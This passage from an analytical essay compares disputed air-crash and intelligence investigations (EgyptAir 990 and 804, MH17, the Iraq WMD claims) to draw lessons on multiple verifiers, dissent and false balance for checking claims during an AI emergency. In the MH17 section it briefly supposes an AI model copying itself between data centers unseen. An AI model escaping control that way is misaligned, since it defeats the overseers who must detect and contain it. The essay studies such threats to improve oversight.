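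The autopilot disconnected at 1:49:45. Eight seconds later the throttles moved to idle. A second after that, the elevators, which are hinged surfaces on the tail that tilt the nose up or down, moved sharply to a nose-down position. The captain returned 12 seconds into the dive, asking, "What's happening?" Both elevators soon began to move back up, but at 1:50:21 the right one went down while the left one kept moving up. Someone cut off the fuel to both engines, and the captain said "pull with me" three times before the recorders lost power. Radar data indicate that the plane came out of the dive at about 16,000 feet, climbed to about 25,000 and then fell into the sea.

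Salvage crews recovered about 70 percent of the plane that year. They found four of the six hydraulic actuators that move the elevators, and five of the six bellcranks, the lever assemblies that pass the pilots' commands to the actuators. The rivets in all five bellcranks had broken. Boeing designed the rivets to break if an actuator jams, but hitting the sea can also break them. One actuator had a broken pin and a spring coil out of place.

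The data recorder stored the position of the elevators, but not how far the pilots moved their control columns or how hard they pushed. Investigators on both sides knew roughly where the elevators had gone but disagreed about what had moved them. The journalist David Learmount, who compared the two reports for *Flight International* in 2002, found that they agreed only on the path the plane had flown.

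### Where the findings part

The NTSB considered many possible faults and ruled out all but four because the others could not have produced elevator movements like those recorded. Each of the four involved two failures on the right side. Engineers reproduced them on a 767 on the ground and calculated the effects of each at Flight 990's speed.

Three actuators drive each elevator. If two of them fail in the nose-down direction, they overpower the third and push the elevator down until the air pushes back equally hard. At 280 knots, the plane's speed when the dive began, the forces balance at about 6 degrees. The table shows the nose-down position the NTSB predicted for each elevator at the start of the dive, and the last row gives the recorded positions.

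| Failure on the right side | Right elevator | Left elevator |
|---|---|---|
| Two actuators disconnect | 6° | No change |
| Two actuators jam | 6° | 4° |
| One actuator jams and one disconnects | 6° | 2.1° |
| A control cable jams and breaks | 1.4° to 5.0° | 1.2° to 3.9° |
| Recorded on Flight 990 | 3.8° | 3.4° |

The two sides disagree about this first movement. The NTSB held that an elevator with two failed actuators would not have stopped at 3.8 degrees. One version of the cable failure matched the starting positions, but the match lasted only a few seconds. In any case, either pilot could have corrected that failure by pulling back on his control column.

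Pilots from Boeing, EgyptAir, the NTSB and the US aviation regulator (the FAA) then flew the three actuator failures in Boeing's simulator. They recovered from all three, even when they waited 20 seconds before trying.

The Egyptians answered the draft in 43 pages of comments, which the NTSB attached to its final report. They objected that the 6 degrees was a Boeing calculation with no stated margin of error, and that ground tests had contradicted other Boeing predictions. They argued that a partial failure, or a pilot pulling against the fault, might have produced a smaller movement. They added that near-weightlessness during the dive would have made it harder to pull on the controls, and that the simulator could not reproduce this.

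They also pointed out that Boeing had no validated data above Mach 0.91, although the plane had reached Mach 0.99. They asked for wind-tunnel tests at those speeds and said the NTSB and Boeing refused, even though Boeing had just tested a newer 767 at up to Mach 0.97.

The objection about speed is reasonable for the later part of the dive, including the split, but it applies much less to the first movement, which happened at a lower speed, where flight tests had validated Boeing's data. The NTSB calculated that an actuator failure could match the recording only if the air forces on the elevator were about 79 percent greater than it had assumed. An error that large is hard to believe. Still, the NTSB relied on figures from the company whose plane was under suspicion, and a test by an outside laboratory might have been more persuasive to the Egyptians.

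The damaged parts were less conclusive. The NTSB measured the gap around the misplaced spring and found that even two stray coils would fit without jamming anything. It thought the impact or the salvage work had probably broken the rivets, but conceded that it could not tell from the wreckage alone whether an actuator had jammed. The Egyptians considered unexplained damage in the system under suspicion the best evidence of a defect.

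### The case against the pilot

After ruling out the mechanical failures, the NTSB turned to the relief first officer. The throttles had moved before the nose dropped, and more than twice as fast as the automatic system could move them, so someone had pulled them back by hand before there was any dive to react to. The NTSB was confident that the relief first officer was alone. He had not called for help or audibly reacted to the dive, and he did not answer when the captain asked what was happening. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB attributed the crash to his "flight control inputs" and said that it had not determined his reason for making them.

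The Egyptians had good objections to some of this. They argued that a pilot who wanted to crash would have added power instead of cutting it, pushed the elevators further, and closed the cockpit door. The NTSB had treated high engine power as a sign of intent in an earlier SilkAir crash.

The Egyptians also questioned the analysis of the pilots' voices. The NTSB associated a rise in pitch of about 30 percent with the first stage of stress. It took the relief first officer's rise of no more than 25 percent as a sign of calm, but the captain's pitch had risen by only 29 percent when he asked what was happening. The captain's pitch later rose by up to 65 percent, so there was a real difference between the two men, but the difference in the opening seconds was weak evidence. The Egyptians also wanted proof that the method worked for Egyptians speaking Arabic.

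The Egyptian Civil Aviation Authority concluded that the relief first officer had not deliberately crashed the plane and that the evidence pointed to a defect in the elevator controls, though it could not be sure. It also thought he might have been avoiding another aircraft.

The NTSB has the stronger case on what moved the elevators. Egypt's main theory requires two failures that fit the recording poorly, and it requires that a former flight instructor failed to correct them. The NTSB doesn't explain why the pilot would have acted as he did, but the lack of a known motive isn't evidence that an actuator broke. Much of the Egyptian response argues against a "deliberate act theory", but the NTSB's final report reaches no conclusion about what the pilot intended.

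The theory about another aircraft was weaker still, but Egypt could not test it properly. One radar station had recorded unexplained signals near the plane. The US Air Force attributed them to interference from another radar, and it was probably right, because other stations covering the same area had not recorded them. Egypt made 18 requests for radar information, and American officials refused eight of them, saying the data were classified. When the lead investigator withholds evidence, other participants find it hard to abandon even a poor theory.

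### Stakes and costs

Each finding served the interests of the country that made it. EgyptAir was Egypt's national airline, and the authority that disputed the NTSB's finding also regulated the airline and drew on its experts. Boeing was an American manufacturer, and a defect in the elevator controls would have cast doubt on every 767 and on the FAA, which had approved the design. These interests are a reason to be wary of both findings, but we can't tell from them which is wrong.

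Boeing was also a possible source of common-cause error, because it supplied the simulator and much of the data that both teams used. For most of the first year, the Egyptians had to send their technical requests to Boeing through the NTSB.

The Egyptians lost confidence in the investigation within weeks. They complained that NTSB officials had leaked parts of the cockpit recording less than two days after the recorders were recovered, before a working group had prepared a transcript. Translators had first given the relief first officer's phrase as "I place my fate in the hands of God", which sounds far more like a farewell than "I rely on God". The Egyptians said that people in their country often use the phrase to ask for help with an everyday task. The NTSB also announced that it was considering handing the case to the FBI. The Egyptians said that from then on they constantly had to argue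 against the suicide theory.

The NTSB delivered its draft after almost 18 months and adopted the final report 11 months later, in March 2002. Egyptian investigators worked in Washington for about ten months of that time, and their authority later wrote a second full report.

Egypt also objected to the salvage work. Crews returned to the site in spring 2000 and raised the left engine, but they found only one of the missing parts on Egypt's list, a wing actuator. The Egyptians said that the NTSB had scheduled ten days for the operation, stopped after two and never consulted them. The NTSB dates the work from March 29 to April 3. Nobody has found the other two elevator actuators, which might have shown whether Egypt was right.

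### What the dissent changed

The Egyptian comments improved the official report, at least in small ways. The Egyptians complained that the draft left out an exchange in which the relief first officer offered to eat first and come back later. The offer makes it less likely that he was scheming to get into the cockpit, and the final report includes it. They also objected to a statement that he had pushed harder on the controls when he "heard" the captain returning, because nobody could know what he had heard. In the final version, the NTSB wrote only that the timing was consistent with his pushing harder when the captain returned.

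The Egyptians' work on the rivets was more important. They pressed the NTSB to have the broken rivets examined, and in June 2000 they wrote directly to the FAA about possible defects in the elevator system. That summer the FAA ordered airlines to check the rivets on every 767, and the following March it required regular checks. By the Egyptians' count, more than 152 rivets were defective.

The Egyptians say their letter prompted both orders. They may be overstating its role, because Boeing had told the NTSB in March 2000 about broken rivets on another airline's 767, and the FAA might have acted anyway. The NTSB found in tests that rivet failures would not have produced the movements recorded on Flight 990. The Egyptians probably helped to find a real hazard even though they were wrong about the crash, a benefit of redundancy that a voting panel's error rates do not measure.

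But the dissent did not settle the cause, and Annex 13 has no procedure for settling it. The NTSB addressed some of the 45 numbered comments in its analysis but was not required to answer each one, so readers have to work out which objections still hold. Learmount judged that the report had "failed to lay this accident to rest".

### Flash Airlines and EgyptAir 804

Egypt led the next disputed investigation itself. On January 3, 2004, a Boeing 737 operated by Egypt's Flash Airlines dived into the Red Sea after taking off at night from Sharm el-Sheikh for Paris via Cairo, killing all 148 people on board. FlightGlobal reported that the Egyptian investigators found no conclusive evidence of a probable cause and listed several technical faults as possibilities.

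The NTSB and the BEA, France's air-accident agency, disagreed with the report in comments appended to it. Both thought the captain had lost his sense of which way the plane was turning. The BEA said it could not rule out two of the faults, but that the crew could still have controlled the plane if either had occurred.

Boeing's agreement with the NTSB adds little support, since the company had an obvious interest. The BEA's agreement adds more, because France had no stake in defending a Boeing aircraft and many of the passengers were bound for Paris. Flight 990 had no comparable third investigator. Such an investigator could have assessed the calculation behind the 6 degrees, though it could not have supplied the missing actuators.

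The third case, which was slower and more bitter, began on May 19, 2016, when an EgyptAir Airbus A320 flying from Paris to Cairo as Flight 804 crashed in the Mediterranean, killing all 66 people on board. Egypt again led the investigation, and the BEA took part because France was the state of design. In December 2016 Egypt announced that it had found traces of explosives on human remains, and it transferred the case to its attorney general.

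The safety investigation then stalled. In July 2018, with no final report to which it could append its dissent, the BEA published its own view that a fire had probably broken out in the cockpit. The Flight Safety Foundation's *BEA Pushes Egypt for Continuation of EgyptAir Flight 804 Crash Investigation* called this an unusual step. Egypt's prosecutor general dismissed the French view as "baseless", according to Enterprise's *Egypt rejects French claims that flight 2016 EgyptAir plane crashed*.

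The Egyptian Aircraft Accident Investigation Directorate's final report, *EgyptAir A320 Aircraft crash in the Mediterranean* (2024), appeared more than eight years after the crash. It concludes that explosive material in the galley behind the cockpit started a fire that spread to the co-pilot's oxygen supply. The Directorate relied on the traces of TNT, heat damage near the galley, and a lavatory smoke alarm that went off 46 seconds before the one in the electronics bay.

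The BEA replied that the cockpit microphone would normally have picked up an explosion in the galley, and that the Egyptians had offered no analysis of any such sound. It also said their list omitted four heat-damaged pieces of the cockpit. It thought a fire that started in the storage box for the co-pilot's oxygen mask, fed by leaking oxygen, better explained the recordings, but it could not say what had ignited the fire.

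The BEA's account is more convincing. By the Egyptians' own timeline, the co-pilot called out "Fire" 44 seconds before the lavatory alarm, as one would expect if the fire began beside him. According to FlightGlobal, the call also came within six seconds of the first sound of flowing oxygen. Each side's interests are less clear than in the earlier cases. A finding that a bomb caused the crash would have cleared EgyptAir's maintenance staff but raised questions about security in Paris. A fire in the oxygen system could embarrass both the airline and Airbus, so the BEA's finding did not fully protect French industry.

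The two sides even disagreed about what French participation meant. The Egyptians wrote that a French forensic expert had not objected to the first TNT result and had agreed to a more sensitive test, which confirmed it. The BEA said the French experts were only observers and did not consider the results conclusive. The body leading an investigation can cite outside experts' presence as agreement unless those experts are free to record their own view of each test.

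The Egyptians printed the BEA's comments in an appendix, with a reply beside each one. They wrote "No change in the Final report" next to the objections to the bomb scenario. The BEA's *Accident to the Airbus A320 registered SU-GCC* directs readers to that appendix and to the agency's study of oxygen fires.

A British inquest into the death of one passenger later agreed with the BEA that the fire was probably associated with the co-pilot's oxygen supply. *Inquest into the death of Richard Osman in EgyptAir flight MSR804 concludes*, by Stewarts, the law firm that represented his family, notes that international rules call for a final report within 12 months if possible and an interim statement on each anniversary if not. Egypt missed the 12-month target by more than seven years. Dissent is appended to the final report, so whoever leads an investigation can postpone the dissent by not finishing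 the report. This weakness would be far more serious for AI claims, where a government might already be using emergency powers.

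## Flight MH17: official findings against counter-claims

On July 17, 2014, a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. The Boeing 777 was flying from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur, above a war between the Ukrainian army and separatists backed by Russia, and each side blamed the other. Several investigators with different powers and interests then worked on the case. A Dutch court later found that one side had repeatedly offered forged evidence, whereas both sides in the EgyptAir cases may have believed what they wrote.

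### Who investigated

Ukraine handed the safety investigation to the Netherlands, which had lost the most citizens. The Dutch Safety Board had to find the cause of the crash, but not who was to blame. It concluded in October 2015 that a 9N314M warhead, carried by a Buk surface-to-air missile, had exploded above and to the left of the cockpit. The Board's evidence included the pattern of damage, fragments in the wreckage and in the crew's bodies, a peak of sound in the last milliseconds of the cockpit recording, and paint that matched missile parts found in the area. Simulations placed the launch within a 320-square-kilometer area of eastern Ukraine. Finding the exact spot was outside the Board's mandate.

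That job fell to the Joint Investigation Team (JIT), made up of police and prosecutors from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine, who were looking for people to charge. They had witnesses, classified material and intercepted phone calls. In 2018 they traced the launcher to Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade, based in Kursk, as BenarNews' *Investigators* (2018) reported.

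Bellingcat, a group of online investigators that the British blogger Eliot Higgins founded days before the crash, had named the same brigade in November 2014. It had no legal powers. Its members compared publicly posted photos and videos of a Russian military convoy in June with pictures of a launcher in separatist territory on July 17, and matched them by dents, markings and other details. The JIT later listed 15 such features.

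Russia's defense ministry and Almaz-Antey, the state-owned company that makes the Buk, disputed the official findings. The ministry said Ukrainian forces were responsible. Almaz-Antey knew more about the missile than any other investigator, but the European Union had imposed sanctions on it over the war. The company was in much the same position as an AI developer whose model is under suspicion.

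### Which missile, and from where?

The dispute over the missile was about the ready-made steel fragments packed into a Buk warhead. The older 9N314 warhead has two shapes of fragment, and the newer 9N314M adds a third, shaped like a bow tie. The launch area mattered even more, because separatists held the countryside around Snizhne, where Western investigators thought the missile had come from. Russia's military said Ukrainian troops held Zaroshchenske, a village farther west. Ukraine denied this.

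Almaz-Antey first presented its case on June 2, 2015, as part of an appeal against the sanctions. It said that only a 9M38M1 missile could have made the holes in the plane, and that this model had gone out of production in 1999 and was no longer in Russian service, though Ukraine had bought many. It argued that the missile had come from south of Zaroshchenske and could not have approached head-on from Snizhne, because most of the fragments had traveled along the length of the plane and some had hit the left engine. *MH17 Was Not Shot Down by Russian Missile* (Bodner, 2015) reported that the company's presenters would not say who had controlled Zaroshchenske.

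On October 13, hours before the Dutch Safety Board published its final report, Almaz-Antey held another press conference and named a different missile, the older 9M38. It also said that the wreckage had no bow-tie fragments, although in June it had said they were there. According to Defense News' *Russian firm offers alternative to findings on downing of jet* (2015), the company did not thoroughly explain the change.

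| Finding | Missile | Bow-tie fragments | Launch area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almaz-Antey, June 2015 | 9M38M1 | Present | South of Zaroshchenske |
| Almaz-Antey, October 2015 | 9M38 | Absent | South of Zaroshchenske |
| Dutch Safety Board, October 2015 | 9M38 or 9M38M1 | Present | An area of 320 km² |
| The Hague District Court, 2022 | Buk | Present | A field near Pervomaiskyi, south of Snizhne |

The company had run two tests. In July it exploded a 9N314M warhead next to a metal mock-up of a Boeing 777's nose, placed as if the missile had come from Zaroshchenske. It said this reproduced the damage to MH17, according to Al Defaiya's *VKO Almaz Antey Experiments Disprove MH17 Findings* (2015). For the second test it cut the front off an old Ilyushin Il-86 airliner, exploded a 9M38M1 missile beside it, and said the damage did not look like MH17's.

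These tests are hard to reconcile. In July the company matched the damage using the warhead that it ruled out in October. It may have meant only that the direction of the damage matched, but then the test was not evidence for the older missile. The 9M38M1 that it blew up came from Russia's defense ministry, although the company had said in June that Russia no longer used that type.

The Dutch Safety Board had to answer much of this in writing, because Russia took part in the safety investigation and could comment on the draft. The Board's *Appendix V Consultation Part A* prints each comment with a reply, which makes the dispute easier to follow than the one over Flight 990. Some objections were technical. Russia's aviation agency pointed out that the Dutch models had warhead fragments flying out at angles between 72 and 109 degrees, when the real range was 68 to 124. The Board put Almaz-Antey's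 new data on the warhead into its simulations and published the results. The estimated launch area grew from about 250 square kilometers in the draft to a final 320, but it did not move to Zaroshchenske.

The agency also argued that one recovered bow-tie fragment, at 5.5 grams, was too light, because in a test by Almaz-Antey such fragments still weighed at least 7.2 grams after passing through five millimeters of steel. The Board replied, plausibly but without a measurement, that fragments chip and shatter as they go through a plane. The criminal investigators later measured the weight loss by exploding a complete missile. Some bow-tie fragments that started at 8.1 grams weighed 2.5 grams afterward, so a 5.7-gram fragment from a crew member's body could easily have been a bow-tie.

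The Russian agency's best objection may have been that nobody could assign the fragments to a particular warhead without analyzing the metal. The Board answered that this was irrelevant and that a match with an intact warhead would be impossible, since manufacturers used cheap steel from many batches. The criminal investigators analyzed the metal anyway. They found that the fragment from the crew member's body was almost indistinguishable in composition from other fragments in bodies and wreckage, and from the bow ties in one of their reference warheads. Their analysis addressed the objection that the Board had dismissed, and the result went against Russia.

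The Board refused to accept Almaz-Antey's test as part of the investigation because the company had not announced it beforehand and no other state could attend. That seems the right rule, because an investigator who sees only the results of a test can't tell how many other tests the company ran.

### How the court treated Almaz-Antey

A criminal court gave the claim about Zaroshchenske its most thorough hearing. The JIT had named four suspects in 2019, three Russians and a Ukrainian, all separatist commanders. None attended the trial, but one, Oleg Pulatov, sent lawyers, who relied on Almaz-Antey's calculations.

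In The Hague District Court's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022), the judges accepted the company's representative as an expert but not as independent. They did not reject his findings for that reason, but they required the company to show its work in a way that others could check and reproduce. Experts from the Netherlands Aerospace Centre and the Belgian Royal Military Academy both said they could not follow its methods, so the judges gave the launch calculation no weight. The ruling does not show where the calculation went wrong, because nobody outside the company could inspect it. The same rule would suit an AI developer's account of its own model rather well. Verifiers would hear the account but count only the parts that someone else could repeat.

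Pulatov's lawyers also presented reports from an American agency that agreed with Almaz-Antey. The judges found that the agency had repeated the company's premises and conclusions without investigating for itself, so its reports were not an independent check on the company's calculation. The agency also suggested that a Ukrainian crew had aimed at an Air India plane and hit MH17 by mistake. That plane was already far out of range when the missile was launched, and a launcher radar aimed at it would have been pointing away from MH17.

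### What the separate lines of evidence added

The court located the launch site from photographs of a smoke trail, not from a simulation. A man in the town of Torez took one from his balcony at 4:25 p.m., and two more, taken in Snizhne by an unidentified person, were online that day. Each photo gives only a direction, and the directions cross slightly west of Pervomaiskyi.

Other evidence pointed to the same place. Satellite images showed that a corner of a field there had darkened between July 16 and July 20, with tracks more than three meters wide leading to it. In calls intercepted on the morning of July 17, separatists discussed a Buk that was on its way to "Pervomaiske". The escorts' phones moved between transmission masts along the route they described, and photos and videos showed a launcher on a white-cabbed Volvo truck in several towns on that route. One video showed the launcher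 with four missiles, but one was missing when it was in Luhansk the next morning.

One witness, a separatist fighter known as M58, said he saw the launch. He said his comrades were happy at first because they thought they had hit a military plane, then horrified when they learned it was a civilian one. The defense questioned him for several days. He was inconsistent about times and distances, and the judges relied on his account of the main events but not on those details.

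Ukraine's security service supplied much of the evidence, which is a weakness because Ukraine was both a party to the war and a member of the JIT. Meduza's *Russia appeals U.N. aviation authority ruling holding it responsible for 2014 downing* (2025) reports that Russia's foreign ministry has complained of "fabricated evidence" from Ukraine and called the Netherlands an interested party. This would be a serious objection if the case had rested on the phone calls alone. But the court, though a single verifier, had several separate sources, so a forger of the calls would also have needed to match strangers' photographs, satellite images, and metal lodged in the frame of the plane. The judges thought it inconceivable that anyone could have made so much consistent evidence, of such different kinds, so quickly and without leaving a trace.

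On November 17, 2022, the court sentenced Igor Girkin, Sergei Dubinskiy and Leonid Kharchenko to life imprisonment in their absence and acquitted Pulatov. It also criticized the prosecutors for leaving the judges to decide whether to add certain relevant documents to the file, and for putting an application online during the trial that presented their evidence without the defense's objections. The judges called this a violation of due process, but found that it had not made the trial unfair. They also rejected the prosecutors' theory that the four men had formed a close-knit group set on shooting down planes. An official team can be right about the main question and still be careless or overconfident about others, and in this case a separate body identified the errors.

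The JIT also checked claims made by others. In 2022, names and photos of four Russian soldiers circulated on Twitter as the crew that had fired the missile. The JIT obtained the material behind the posts, including a personnel list that it already had, and found no indication that any of the four was involved, according to the Dutch police's *Transcript of press conference JIT MH17 on 8 February 2023* (2023). Without an official team that had access to better records, the accusation might have persisted. The JIT never identified the crew. It found strong indications that President Vladimir Putin had decided to supply the launcher, but not enough evidence for new prosecutions, and it suspended its work.

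Two international bodies ruled on Russia's responsibility as a state in 2025. In May the 36-member Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) voted that Russia had broken the treaty ban on using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The Council had never before decided the merits of a dispute between ICAO members. In July the European Court of Human Rights also found Russia responsible. Much of the evidence for both judgments came from the same Dutch-led work, so they hardly count as separate investigations, and they add less to our confidence about the missile than the photographs from Torez and Snizhne do.

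The official finding on the cause came 15 months after the crash, the verdict more than eight years after and the ICAO vote almost eleven years after. The disaster has cost the Dutch government more than €220 million, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch government's MH17 costs rise to €220 million* (2026). Bellingcat named the brigade in less than four months, at a tiny fraction of the cost. But its method depends on what members of the public see and record, such as a missile launcher passing on a trailer. They would not see a model copying itself between data centers. Open-source investigators may do better with an AI-run attack that takes down services people use, because outsiders can measure the failures.

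### Contradiction as a tactic

Russian officials never settled on one alternative explanation. On July 21, 2014, four days after the crash, the defense ministry presented satellite pictures that it said showed a Ukrainian Buk battery near Zaroshchenske. At the same briefing, it said radar had picked up a Ukrainian military jet climbing toward the airliner. Bellingcat concluded in May 2015 that the satellite pictures were doctored and resembled older images on Google Earth. The Hague judges later found that Russian material had repeatedly turned out to be forged or to show clear signs of tampering, though they did not name particular items.

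In 2015, Almaz-Antey told reporters that a Buk had hit the plane, while Russia's aviation agency asked the Dutch Safety Board not to rule out a missile fired from another aircraft. The Board replied that no such missile had bow-tie fragments and that radar showed no military plane nearby. Russia's account of its radar records also changed. In 2015 the agency said that it had kept a video of the radar screen, that the rules did not require it to save raw data, and that it had handed over everything it had. The following year the defense ministry announced that it had found raw data. Sputnik (2022) reported that after the verdict the foreign ministry complained that the court file did not include the "primary raw data from Russian radars".

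Investigators can honestly change their accounts. The Dutch Safety Board revised its own draft and explained the revisions, whereas Almaz-Antey mostly did not explain its changes. A government trying to establish what happened would want to know which of its accounts was true. If it only wants other people to think that nobody can know, it doesn't need to choose, and each new account gives journalists something else to report.

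The doubt helped Russia at the UN as well as in news coverage. In July 2015 Malaysia asked the Security Council to set up an international tribunal for those responsible. Eleven of the 15 members voted in favor and three abstained, but Russia vetoed the proposal, arguing that a tribunal was premature and questioning whether the investigation was impartial. The Dutch Safety Board had not yet published its final report, so Russia could say that the facts were still unsettled. The case went to a Dutch court instead, and Russia has since cited the Dutch role as a reason to reject the result.

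### How people respond when experts conflict

Experiments suggest that this kind of doubt is easy to create. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), the psychologist Derek Koehler told all participants how many experts on a panel took each side of a question. Some also read a comment from one expert on each side. These participants perceived less agreement among the experts and saw less difference between nearly unanimous panels and split ones. They were also less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy, even on questions with a strong consensus. The comments had these effects even though the participants had the counts they needed to discount a lone dissenter.

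Dixon and Clarke found something similar in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science* (2013). They randomly assigned 327 people to read a news article that claimed a link between vaccines and autism, denied it, balanced the two claims, or covered an unrelated subject. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism, apparently because they were more likely to believe that medical experts were divided.

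Later studies tested remedies. *Neutralizing Misinformation Through Inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) reported an experiment with 714 Americans in which an article giving equal voice to climate scientists and contrarians lowered people's estimates of the scientific consensus. Telling readers about the consensus beforehand, or explaining how false balance misleads, countered the effect. *When Fairness Is Flawed* (Imundo and Rapp, 2022) reported three experiments, also on climate change, in which false balance again reduced perceived consensus and a reminder of where most experts stood helped. These results are more hopeful than Koehler's. A bare count of votes may be too abstract to offset the effect of a vivid quotation, while a sentence saying which side the evidence supports may work better.

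None of these studies concerned an attack or an emergency, and their participants read short texts on subjects where many experts had already reached a consensus. In the first week of an AI emergency, there may be three verifiers and no settled consensus to remind people of. A lone dissent could well have a larger effect then, and by the earlier calculation, one of three honest verifiers will often disagree with the other two.

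### Did the counter-claims need a platform?

Someone who favors a single authoritative body could argue that the number of MH17 investigations helped Russia. With so many reports, Almaz-Antey's looked like just another one, and newspapers covered its press conference on the same day as the Dutch one. With a single official finding, the argument goes, the counter-claims would have had nowhere to appear.

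The dates are evidence against this. Russia's defense ministry gave its briefing 15 months before the Dutch Safety Board's final report, when there was no official finding on the missile to contradict. Neither the Russian government nor Almaz-Antey needed to be admitted as a verifier to publicize its claims. The government had its own television channels and a permanent seat on the Security Council, and Almaz-Antey hired a convention center. Without Bellingcat and the JIT, the counter-claims would still have reached their audience, but two of their best-informed critics would have been missing.

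Taking part in the official process hurt Russia's case more than it helped. Unlike at a press conference, Russia's aviation agency had to put its objections in writing, with angles and weights in grams, which others could then test.

The objection is stronger for a government with fewer resources or a company without a television channel. A formal dissent from a recognized institute would help them a great deal, because they could quote a credible expert. Egypt's comments on Flight 990 had more standing than a statement from EgyptAir alone would have had. Doubts from one academic laboratory on an official panel would help a developer deny an AI emergency more than statements from its own press office would.

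A single body does not prevent the opposite tactic of rejecting whatever body exists and asking for another. Russia's foreign ministry said in May 2025 that it had offered the ICAO Council a full and independent international investigation, and that the Council had refused for political reasons. In September, Russia appealed the Council's decision to the International Court of Justice. It argued that the aviation treaty does not apply in armed conflict and that investigators had disregarded Russian evidence, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Files ICJ Appeal Over MH17 Plane Crash Ruling* (2025). In November 2026, the ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said that Russia aimed to expose the bias of the investigators and courts, and that the Council's decision was frozen in the meantime, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей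 по MH17* (2026).

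## Iraq 2002–2003: many intelligence services, shared sources and two inspection bodies

In March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, arguing that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. Several American intelligence agencies and their foreign counterparts had assessed these claims, and two international bodies had inspectors in Iraq. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched for the weapons, found that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. These findings showed that the nuclear inspectors had been right and the intelligence services mostly wrong.

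The main American assessment was the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, a joint judgment by the intelligence agencies. The *Case Study* published in 2005 by the WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, explains in detail how the agencies got it wrong.

### Curveball

In the estimate, the agencies expressed "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. They relied heavily on reports that Iraq was making germs in mobile plants, and nearly all of those reports came from one Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball. *The Curveball Saga* (Drogin and Goetz, 2005) reported that Germany's foreign intelligence agency, the BND, handled him.

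The BND questioned Curveball and passed the results to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), but it would not let the Americans question him, saying that he refused to speak to them. The DIA circulated almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001 without trying to find out whether he was reliable. Its officials considered themselves a "conduit" and left the checking to the analysts who read the reports. The analysts could judge whether his story was consistent and technically plausible, but not whether he had been where he claimed.

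The agencies grew more confident anyway. In December 2000 they wrote that one credible source suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, but that they could not confirm it. By September 2002 George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, told senators "we know" that Iraq could make such agents in mobile units. Curveball's reports even influenced assessments in areas where he claimed no inside knowledge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*.

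The agencies attributed their claims about the mobile plants to "multiple sensitive sources". Besides Curveball, there were three sources, who each supplied one report. The DIA warned in May 2002 that one of them was a fabricator, but it did not withdraw his report, and analysts started using it again two months later. Another took back his story after the war.

The agreement between countries was equally weak evidence. At a meeting in 2001, every participating service judged the core of Curveball's reporting reliable, and a CIA official cited this in December 2002 as a reason to believe him. But the services were all assessing one man's story, so their agreement was a common-cause error and did not confirm his account.

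Some of the services also had doubts that they did not express officially. In April 2002 a service other than the BND told the CIA that parts of Curveball's behavior were typical of fabricators, yet it continued to back his reporting. That autumn, according to a CIA division chief, a BND representative told him over lunch that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be making things up. The representative added that the BND would deny this if asked, to avoid embarrassment. In December the BND again refused to let the CIA see Curveball, but agreed that the United States could use his information publicly if it protected him.

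The best check on Curveball's story came from satellite images, which did not depend on him. In 2001 two foreign intelligence services pointed out that the images showed a wall across the path his trucks supposedly took. American analysts set this aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool them.

CIA officers argued about him on December 19, 2002. An operations officer said that the supposed corroboration showed only that he had visited certain places, and that he could have found some of his material in public sources. An analyst replied that his reports were detailed and technically accurate. The official who had called the meeting trusted the analyst, who knew the case best, and played down the doubts in his written summary.

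Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the mobile plants to the UN Security Council on February 5, 2003. According to the National Security Archive, a research center that publishes declassified documents, he held up a vial of powder and said that, if it were a biological weapon, it could kill thousands of people. Powell had spent days removing doubtful claims from the speech, but the WMD Commission found no evidence that CIA leaders had told him of the doubts about Curveball. The division chief said he had raised them with Tenet and Tenet's deputy, John McLaughlin. Tenet denied it, and McLaughlin did not remember a warning. BND officials told Drogin and Goetz that they had described the information to the Americans as "not proven" and were shocked to hear Powell use it.

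When the CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. Travel records had already shown that he was outside Iraq in 1998, the year he claimed to have been present at an accident that killed 12 workers at a germ-production site. The CIA withdrew his reports and suspected that he had lied to get asylum. Interviewing him once and checking his travel history revealed more about his reliability than the opinions of all the services that had read his reports.

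### The aluminum tubes

The nuclear claim depended mainly on aluminum tubes, and the agencies openly disagreed about their purpose. According to the New York Times, the agencies learned in early 2001 that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 high-strength tubes from Hong Kong. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, while others thought they were for rockets.

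| Body | Likely use of the tubes | Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear program? |
|---|---|---|
| CIA and DIA | Centrifuges | Yes |
| National Security Agency and National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | Centrifuges | Yes |
| Department of Energy | Rockets | Yes, on other evidence |
| State Department intelligence bureau | Rockets | A limited effort at most |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), March 2003 | Rockets | No evidence of it |

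The evidence that the tubes were for rockets was strong. They matched the tubes in Iraq's 81-millimeter rockets in alloy, diameter and wall thickness, and Iraq had declared those rockets to inspectors in 1996. Even so, the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which had the government's experts on conventional weapons, called rockets a "highly unlikely" use. Its two main rocket analysts did not know the Iraqi rocket's dimensions, the most useful fact in the case. The Department of Energy had published the dimensions in August 2001, but the analysts said they never received the report. The Army's opinion still made the CIA more confident.

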